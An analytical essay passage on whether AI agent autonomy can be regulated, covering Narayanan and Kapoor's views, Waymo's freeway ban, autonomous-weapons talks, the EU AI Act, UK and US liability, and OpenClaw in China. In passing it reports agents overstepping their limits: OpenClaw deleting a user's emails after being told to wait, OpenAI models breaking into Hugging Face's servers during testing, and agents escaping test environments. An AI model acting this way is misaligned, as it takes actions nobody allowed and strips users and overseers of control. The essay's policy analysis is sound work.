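Narayanan and Kapoor in effect reply that the figure of 14 is wrong, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". If a firm expects accidents, refunds and lost customers to cost it more than 4, supervision is the better choice even without a penalty. Organisations also tend to test a system on unimportant work before they trust it with anything serious, which would weed out many bad systems.

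They don't claim that markets always manage this. Companies have raced to the bottom on safety many times, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists American steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants, garment factories and early aviation. Those races happened because the harm from poor safety fell on other people, and customers couldn't easily tell which products were dangerous. The races ended once regulators made companies bear the consequences through inspections, liability or labelling. In terms of the game, the regulators imposed a penalty above 4. The industries survived, and companies in them kept competing.

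Narayanan and Kapoor's main modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo had a reputation for caution and the best safety record. Cruise expanded more aggressively and had worse results, and Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax. Uber had to sell its unit, and Cruise was due to shut down in 2025. Tesla, which critics have often accused of using its customers as test subjects, was facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped Waymo succeed, and they point out that Cruise fell behind in large part because it lost its licence.

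This is good evidence that the most reckless firm doesn't always win, but weaker evidence for leaving the matter to the market, because a regulator took away Cruise's licence. Four companies are also a small sample, and Waymo's very rich parent, Alphabet, could afford to wait. A cautious firm can still run into trouble, as Waymo did when California barred its cars from freeways in November 2026.

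Waymo, the cautious winner in this comparison, runs cars with nobody at the wheel, a point Narayanan and Kapoor don't dwell on. Competition and regulation together favored a safer kind of autonomy but didn't keep a human driver in charge. Waymo's success may reassure people who fear reckless agents, but it offers little comfort to those who want humans to make the decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as a counterexample. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to respond. When a car hits someone, people can usually work out whether the car was at fault, but it is far harder to prove that a feed made a teenager unhappy, and researchers still argue about it. Some harms from AI agents will probably be easy to trace and others hard. A company will hear the same day if its agent deletes a customer's database,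 but it may never find out that its agent turns down slightly too many good job applicants, and its profits won't suffer.

Narayanan and Kapoor see no obvious reason for countries to race to deploy civilian AI carelessly, since most of the accidents would happen at home. They compare it to nuclear power. States raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power plants, and a public backlash held the nuclear power industry back in many countries. This is the best counterexample to step 5 in the debate. Nuclear power offered real economic advantages, yet some countries largely gave it up and were not displaced by rivals as a result. The comparison is weaker if AI raises growth by close to as much as in Sytsma's more extreme runs, because no country risked falling that far behind by going without nuclear power.

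In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later restatement of their view, Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, which gives individuals, organisations and governments many chances to shape what happens. Dafoe could agree that these chances exist, but he argues that competition affects which ones people can take without losing ground to rivals.

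### The rush that hadn't happened yet

Regulation works only if it arrives in time, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2025 that very fast adoption could defeat it. But they wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even where no regulation prevented it. They called the speed of adoption a key thing to watch.

AI adoption in general has been fast. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 88% of organisations now use AI, and generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. These figures don't refute the claim, because they include people who only ask a chatbot for a recipe. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an earlier survey. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

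Programming is a more serious problem for them, because the claim is out of date for software. Many programmers now let Claude Code run commands without asking, and Amazon's Kiro was working on live systems before an Amazon cloud service went down. Changing live systems that other businesses rely on is surely a consequential task.

It has held up better elsewhere. In March 2026, the DRCF still considered most deployments well short of full autonomy. But nobody publishes a count of the important decisions that AI systems make alone, so a rush to autonomy in a less visible industry could be well under way before outsiders noticed.

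In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) describe software work as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering. They argue that AI compresses the middle layer, but that better models alone won't be enough to automate the other two. This may well explain why companies still employ engineers, but not how closely those engineers supervise their agents. A firm can keep its whole staff and still let agents change live systems without anyone checking the changes.

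### Weapons

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. Their reply to the race argument would be much weaker for military AI, because it relies on careless firms bearing the consequences of their accidents and on a regulator that can punish them when they don't. The victims of an autonomous weapon's errors may be foreign civilians, and no regulator has authority over the great powers.

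In war, waiting for a person's approval can also be fatal, which is rarely true in business. If the enemy jams the radio link, a drone that needs its operator's approval becomes useless, while one that chooses its own targets can carry on. A state that promised to keep people in control could remove the approval step with a software update the day after an inspection, so each side would have reason to suspect the other of cheating, even if neither was.

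States have been discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On October 29, 2026, 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, had proposed that the convention's members start negotiating a treaty, meet for fifteen days in each of the next two years, and produce a draft protocol by 2028. A group of seven countries wanted to finish a year sooner.

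The members met in Geneva from November 16 to 20. Russia held up the opening in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention works by consensus, so they couldn't overrule the rest.

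The conference decided that experts would keep drafting rules until 2028 and recommend whether those rules should be legally binding, but it did not agree to start negotiating a new protocol, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The states are in the same position as the firms in the two-firm game, except that nobody can penalise them without their consent. Many of the 98 states would probably never have built such weapons, so they would give up little under a ban. The states with the most to gain from the weapons are the ones whose agreement would matter.

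The willing states could still make a treaty without the others, as they did in 1997 when they banned anti-personnel mines. More than 160 countries joined that ban, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. It held for most of its members for over 25 years. In 2025, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, decided to leave so that they could defend themselves with mines. Most of the other members, which like Tokugawa Japan were farther from the threat, stayed in.

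## What law can attach to, and whom it reaches

The landmine treaty bans an object that an inspector can find and count. Because autonomy isn't an object, a law that limits it has to attach to something else, such as a file, a program, a set of permissions, a place or a person. The same weights can be used in a tool AI or in an agent, and changing one setting can switch an agent from asking for approval of every command to asking for none.

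People who call autonomy a design choice often add that the law can therefore regulate it. That conclusion needs more premises than they usually state:

1. People choose how much autonomy an AI system has.
2. A rule can attach to something they do in making that choice.
3. The rule reaches the people who make it.
4. Somebody can tell when they break it.

Premise 1 is mostly right, although users often reach a level of autonomy without deliberately choosing it, and agents sometimes exceed that level. But the other three premises don't follow from it. For example, people choose what to tell their friends over dinner, but a law against gossip would still fail premise 4.

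### Five things a rule could attach to

| Target | What a rule could require | Who could comply | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Tests before release, protection against theft, limits on training | The developer, until it publishes the weights | Outside evaluations, reports from staff, records of computing power |
| Scaffolding | A stop control that works, activity logs, a cap on unattended work | Whoever writes the program that runs the loop | Inspection of the code, if an inspector can get it |
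| Tools and permissions | The least access a job needs, human approval for listed actions | The deployer, and the bank or email company at the other end | Logs on either side |
| Place of use | A permit to operate on certain roads or exchanges, or in certain hospitals | The operator that wants to work there | People on the spot notice |
| Party answerable for harm | Compensation or a fine after something goes wrong | Anyone the law names who can pay | Someone suffers harm and traces it |

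A rule on weights can act earliest, before anyone has built an agent. The difficulty is deciding which models it should cover. California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU AI Act both pick out models by the computation used to train them, with thresholds of 10^26 and 10^25 operations. A common estimate of that computation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training. The small Qwen model that solved 15 of the 45 hardest coding tasks uses about 3 billion weights per token. To reach even the European threshold, its developers would have to train it on 10^25 ÷ (6 × 3 × 10^9), or about 560 trillion tokens, and developers usually use tens of trillions. A threshold like this catches the strongest models but misses many that can work alone in a loop.

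EU financial rules already cover something like scaffolding. A firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once, whatever its trading program is doing. A similar rule for AI agents could require a stop control that shuts down the program, so that users don't have to run to a computer to stop an agent, as Summer Yue did. Companies that sell agents could comply easily. But a working agent loop takes about 100 lines of code, so people can write their own, and a regulator will seldom see those.

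Rules on tools and permissions can cover agents whose makers the regulator has never heard of. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* summarises the agencies' advice to organisations, most of it about tools and permissions. The agencies recommend giving agents as little access as possible, monitoring them closely, deploying them in phases and requiring a person's approval for high-risk actions.

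The company at the other end of a transaction can also enforce a limit. European banks must check most online payments with two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone. The rule binds the bank, so it applies no matter who built the agent requesting the payment. However, it does not ensure that a human approves the payment if the user has given the agent access to both the password and the phone.

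### Whether safety belongs to the model

Regulators can't inspect everything, so it matters which target they concentrate on. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor argued against concentrating on models, in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Whether an output does harm usually depends on the context in which someone uses it.
2. A person who means harm can keep that context from the model.
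3. So the model often can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one.
4. So defences against misuse have to be mainly outside the model.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures the reader to a malicious web page. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link. A model that writes the email has no access to the page, so it could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on email scanners and lists of known malicious addresses, which work equally well against emails written by people.

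They accept a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so it makes sense to train models to refuse to produce them. They also see an advantage in models that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can look back over hundreds of requests from one account, which is much easier than judging each request as it arrives.

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its use. He argues that the skill is in working out which is best in each case, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

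O'Keefe's position fits agents better, for two reasons. First, Premise 2 is weaker for a system that reads files and web pages as it works. An agent that both writes the email and builds the fake login page has the context that a chatbot lacked in 2024, although a careful criminal could give the two jobs to different agents. Second, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they say its argument applies less strongly to accidents. Nobody misused OpenClaw when it started deleting Yue's emails. When Zhang and colleagues left every forbidden action technically possible, how often agents overstepped depended more on the model than on the harness.

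*AI Safety Is a Category Error* illustrates the opposite view with a system whose only possible outputs are "HotDog" and "Not HotDog". However clever the model inside is, the system can only label pictures of food, and it is safe because an engineer limited its outputs. The example works because the list of outputs is so short. A coding agent with a command line can do almost anything the computer can do, so an engineer can't check every possibility in advance. The more general the agent, the more its safety depends on how the model behaves within the limits.

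In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) connect the dispute to a difference between two professions. Traditional safety engineers judge a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes road layout, speed limits and weather. Researchers who study the most advanced models usually ask questions that don't depend on any one application, such as whether a model could evade human control.

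Cost can help decide between the two levels. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model tends to carry on after a user tells it to stop, and 10,000 companies have deployed it. If the developer can fix this for a million dollars, and each company would otherwise spend 1,000 dollars on its own safeguard, fixing the model saves 9 million dollars. Safeguards are the cheaper option for a problem that arises only in hospitals. If 50 of the companies run hospitals, their safeguards cost 50,000 dollars in total, while a change to the model might make it worse for everyone else. Lawyers call this looking for the least-cost avoider, and Narayanan and Kapoor mention the same principle when they propose that anyone who hosts a model should monitor and report misuse.

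### What the EU AI Act requires

European law uses both levels, regulating AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" helps determine what counts as an AI system under the Act, but a high level of autonomy doesn't by itself add duties, which depend mainly on what the system is for. Annex III lists eight areas, including employment, education, policing and critical infrastructure, in which the Act treats many systems as high-risk.

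Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a more autonomous system needs stronger measures. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, which is sensible given how few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. However, an organisation could appoint a trained overseer and provide a stop button without ensuring that the overseer pays attention.

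Most of this isn't yet in force. The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply in August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them to December 2, 2027. The requirements, including human oversight, stayed the same (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system took effect in August 2026 as planned. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the change only gave Brussels more time. People who want stricter rules can make a similar complaint, because agents went from a novelty to an everyday tool for programmers in less time than the postponement lasts.

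The Act deals fairly well with companies that change a system after buying it. A company that puts its own brand on someone else's system, modifies it substantially or uses it for a high-risk purpose takes on the developer's duties, as Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. For example, a firm that uses a general office agent to reject job applicants can't blame the company that sold it.

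An agent that manages someone's inbox isn't on the high-risk list. The Act's definition of a deployer also leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. So the oversight duty wouldn't have applied to an accident like Yue's even if it had been in force and she had lived in Europe.

The rules on models fill part of this gap. The Act puts extra duties on the developers of models that pose a "systemic risk", and the criteria for designating such a model include its level of autonomy and the tools it can use. European legislators therefore already treat autonomy partly as a property of models. The EU's AI Office gained powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026.

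According to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers published an unusual joint statement on November 16, 2026, calling for stronger testing, oversight and safeguards where a deployment is high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. That would make autonomy a reason for stricter treatment even outside the listed areas.

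### Responsibility in Britain and the United States

British regulators have relied on existing laws. In October 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, warned companies that they remain responsible for personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*). Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". On October 30, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) set out how the existing rules of all four member regulators apply to personal agents.

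This approach makes premise 3 easier to satisfy. A regulator doesn't have to establish whether the model, the scaffolding or a careless prompt caused a leak of customer records, because the company answers for the leak in any case. The approach also removes the temptation to describe a product as independent to escape blame, a practice Timaite and Castelle call agency washing.

The CMA (2026), Britain's competition and consumer regulator, applied the same idea when Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, in the UK on November 24. It told suppliers that customers must be able to easily control what an agent can access and how autonomous it is. Companies must also present an agent as it actually works, which is part of what an autonomy certificate would check. Meta changed its terms and conditions after several weeks of talks with the CMA, which said it would keep reviewing how Muse worked.

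A duty to offer a setting doesn't determine which level people choose. The CMA advised customers to check their permissions regularly and suggested starting with the most limited mode. Going by Claude Code's usage data, many will start there and then loosen the settings as they get tired of the prompts. If so, British consumer law will have made the choice better informed but done little to limit AI autonomy.

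The ICO's own steps were also fairly mild. *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) reports that the ICO had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute and obtained commitments from ten large developers, but had not found anyone in breach. It also acknowledged that current ways of training large models are hard to reconcile with data protection law, and said it was raising the problem with the government.

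Like the DRCF, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), says the company that uses an AI agent is responsible. The DRCF describes agentic AI as a shift from tool to agent, while Ferguson insists that agents are tools. In September 2026, he said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Their disagreement over whether agents are tools doesn't affect this part of the law, since both hold the company responsible.

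Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reads Ferguson's remark that "audit trails tell the real story" as an informal standard for businesses. To defend itself, a company will need records of who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and what limits the software enforced. These records would make breaches much easier to see and let an investigator tell whether a person had chosen a risky setting or the agent had found a way around a safe one.

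Ferguson's comparison doesn't cover the second possibility, because he described a tool that does what someone told it to do, and Yue told OpenClaw to wait. Product law covers tools that malfunction, but claims under it are usually against the manufacturer, whose liability is the least settled part of the law.

### A permit for some roads

In California, operators of driverless cars need permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which can set conditions on where the cars may go. On November 11, 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's cars from freeways. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that the restriction covered Waymo's permits for both carrying passengers and driverless testing, so the company couldn't keep using freeways by classifying its trips as tests.

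According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame the week before. Another had apparently tried to get around a highway patrol car holding back traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions, and Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June to stop them from driving into freeway construction zones. The DMV said the new order would stay in place until Waymo showed it had corrected the problem.

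The order satisfies all the premises. Waymo had chosen to send its cars onto freeways without drivers, the permit covered that choice, and the DMV knew which company held the permit. A breach would be hard to hide, because other drivers can see an empty driver's seat. The DMV didn't have to read model weights or decide what a car intends. It removed the cars' autonomy on freeways, where they had behaved dangerously, and still allowed it on city streets.

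The order applied only to California, but Waymo paused freeway trips in all its markets, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists Phoenix, Miami and Austin as the other areas where it had offered them. A company that runs the same software everywhere has good reason to stop everywhere when one regulator finds a fault.

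Regulators could also restrict where some software agents operate. Whoever controls access to a hospital's records system or a stock exchange can admit only approved agents. But agents do much of their work in ordinary email accounts and on private computers, where no one issues permits. The DMV's method is also slow to prevent the first accidents, since the DMV restricted freeway driving only after several near misses.

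### Gaps in liability

Where no regulator grants permits, the law relies more on holding someone liable after harm occurs. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) finds that important gaps remain, especially for model developers.

Some of the gaps come from laws that require intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that American hacking laws aren't well suited to agents. The main such law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without permission. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, apparently nobody at OpenAI had meant them to. A prosecutor could have charged a human employee who did the same thing on purpose, but when an agent does it, there may be no person with the required intent. Ohm still agrees that an agent's actions aren't independent of the people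 who made it.

Legislators could close this gap without deciding whether machines have intentions. They could make it an offence to run an agent recklessly, just as reckless driving is an offence even if the driver didn't want to hit anyone. Or they could hold a company liable for an agent's intrusion whatever the company's state of mind, which is simpler to prove but harsher on a company that had taken every reasonable precaution.

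Another gap arises when the developer and the deployer are separate. In 2024 the FTC penalised Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson dissented, arguing that a developer shouldn't be punished because other people could misuse a general tool, and the FTC cancelled the order a year later. His dissent is consistent with his view that the user of a tool is responsible for it. But together, the two positions make it hard to hold a model's developer responsible when a customer's agent does harm.

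There are some ways around this. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the FTC can hold the leading developers to the safety commitments they made at the White House in autumn 2026. The FTC has also opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic that reportedly covers agents that got out of their test environments. The developers were running those agents themselves, so the investigation may not settle what they owe when someone else runs their agents.

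The EU is due to go further on December 9, 2026, when its revised Product Liability Directive starts treating software, including AI, as a product. An injured person will then be able to claim compensation for a defect without proving that the maker was careless. Free and open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt. The exemption protects volunteers, who could hardly afford to publish software if they were liable for its defects, but it also means that someone harmed by an agent built from such software may be able to sue only the agent's user.

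Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the problem has lasted because safety depends on context, so several parties contribute to an accident and nobody has a good rule for dividing liability among them. If safety were a property of models, a developer could test a model, publish a guarantee and pay when the guarantee failed. They think developers have a moral responsibility to bear some of the costs of harmful uses, because developers profit from the beneficial ones, but they wrote in 2024 that the law had no tool to enforce this.

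### Proposals to ban

A ban, if it works, avoids the question of how to divide the bill. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face proposed one in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They argue that risks to people increase as people give up more control to a system, and they see a clear benefit in keeping some human control. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way and people found the mistake by checking other warning systems.

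Mitchell and colleagues' scale has several levels, from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next to a fully autonomous agent that writes and runs new code of its own. A law would need a narrower definition, because Claude Code routinely writes and runs new code, usually to do something as harmless as fixing a test. Mitchell and colleagues are mainly concerned with systems that do so outside the limits people have set. But an inspector can't check beforehand whether an agent will stay within those limits, so a developer's promise that it will is hard to enforce. A ban on unattended operation in certain places, or on giving agents certain permissions, would be much easier to enforce.

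Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. A developer presumably couldn't comply by adding approval prompts, because the main ban depends on what a system can do, regardless of who approves its actions.

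This makes the bill less dependent on how deployers behave. Only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, and they need enormous data centres, so a regulator would know where to find them. But the bill is also broad. Reason magazine argued in November 2026 that it would criminalise today's AI, and a ban wide enough to catch every dangerous precursor would probably also stop a good deal of useful work. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI systems that build better AI systems, a priority for the next Congress.

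### OpenClaw in China

Both proposals would be hardest to apply to agents that people assemble for themselves. OpenClaw, for example, is free and works with many different models. China's response to its spread there in early 2026 shows how a powerful government dealt with such a program.

Chinese users took it up within weeks. They called using it "raising lobsters", after its mascot, and in March people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen for engineers to install it for them. That month, Bloomberg reported that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them not to install it on office computers. The authorities were worried about security, with some reason, since an agent that can read files and send messages can also leak what it reads.

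Other officials were promoting OpenClaw. The Longgang district of Shenzhen published draft measures to subsidise businesses that built on it. Chinese AI companies released their own versions, such as Moonshot's Kimi Claw and MiniMax's MaxClaw, which customers didn't have to set up themselves.

The restrictions applied to the use of office computers by employers that the state already controls. These employers can scan their machines for banned software and discipline staff who install it, so the restrictions could probably be enforced about as well as any workplace rule. They didn't cover the code, which anyone could copy, or the models, many of which Chinese companies had released with open weights. A bank employee could still run the same agent at home on a private laptop.

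The Chinese government wanted to keep OpenClaw away from sensitive data while businesses elsewhere experimented with it, and the two policies were compatible. It was not trying to stop the program altogether, so the episode is weak evidence about what a determined ban could achieve. It is better evidence about competition, because local officials proposed subsidising businesses that used the program in the same month that others warned against it.

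The domestic versions of OpenClaw may have done more for state control than the restrictions did. When someone runs OpenClaw at home, only the owner can change its permissions or read its logs. With a hosted version, the company that runs it can do both, and Chinese companies that offer generative AI to the public already have to register with the authorities. Each customer who chose the convenience of a hosted version over installing the original was using an agent whose operator the authorities could contact, instead of one they could hardly see. Hosting doesn't make the agent less autonomous, but it means regulators can apply the law to the company that runs it.

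Suppose instead that a person downloads open weights, writes a short loop and runs the agent at home. The developer has already released the weights and can't take them back. The person wrote the scaffolding, grants the permissions and owns the place of use. Of the five targets, the law can reach only the party answerable for harm in the usual way, and that helps only if a victim can find the person and the person can pay. The person is free to choose how autonomous the agent is, but that choice is very hard to regulate, so the fact that autonomy is a design choice doesn't mean the law can regulate it.

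### Cars, aircraft and ordinary software

Governments regulate many other dangerous products with reasonable success, so it is worth asking what makes those easier.

| | Cost of another copy | Who made it | Where the law can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Thousands of dollars | One of a few dozen companies | Factory, number plate, driving licence, road |
| Airliner | Tens of millions of dollars | Usually Boeing or Airbus | Approval of the design, registration, pilots, airports |
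| Ordinary software | Almost nothing | Usually a company, sometimes volunteers | App stores, sellers, business customers |
| Agent on a company's servers | Computing time for each job | The company | Accounts, logs, tools, the off switch |
| Agent on downloaded weights | A download, plus a suitable computer | A known developer, but often an unknown assembler | Sites that host the file, hardware, services the agent uses |

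A car is expensive to copy, so nearly every car comes from a factory that inspectors can visit, and it has to be used in public to be useful. Aircraft are regulated more strictly. An aviation authority approves the design before an airline can carry passengers in it, then monitors each aeroplane throughout its working life. Small drones are closer to AI agents, because hobbyists can build them from parts. American rules require most drones above 250 grams to broadcast their identity, but someone who builds one at home can leave out the transmitter. An agent running on a laptop is even harder to detect, because nobody can see it the way a neighbour might see a drone overhead.

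A company can fully recall an AI system only while it controls every copy. When Waymo's cars drove into construction zones, the company could change the software in all of them. A provider can likewise withdraw a faulty model from its own servers. But once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone use it, and the old copies will work just as well in ten years.

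Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, objects to the comparison because many proposed rules don't address the technical and strategic difficulty of creating powerful AI safely. The July 2026 intrusion supports this worry. Product law usually requires checks after a product is made and before it is sold, but OpenAI's models did their damage during a test, before there was a product. For the most capable systems, rules that apply only from the point of sale may come too late.

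The law has had mixed success with ordinary software, which is the closest comparison. Music companies never managed to stop people from copying songs, and criminals still sell programs for breaking into computers. But most businesses pay for their software and follow the rules, because they have customers, bank accounts and a reputation to lose. If AI agents follow the same pattern, the law will reach most of the work they do but miss a minority of users, including some it most needs to reach. How much that matters depends on how much damage one of those users can do. Someone with an agent that can find new software flaws could do far more than someone who copies songs illegally.

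For now, hardware requirements make the law somewhat easier to apply. At half a byte per weight, a common level of compression, the small Qwen model with 35 billion weights needs about 17.5 gigabytes of memory, which a good home computer can provide. A model with a trillion weights needs about 500 gigabytes, which usually means a server. The people and companies that run the strongest open models are therefore fewer and easier to find than those who run weaker ones. But developers keep fitting more ability into smaller models, so a rule that relies on expensive hardware will cover less over time.

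The services that agents use are likely to remain a point of control for longer. A home-made agent still needs an email account to send messages and a bank to move money, and the companies that supply them can limit what it does without knowing who built it. This works only when the agent uses the service in the ordinary way. OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's servers through software flaws, so there was no account to suspend or permission to refuse.
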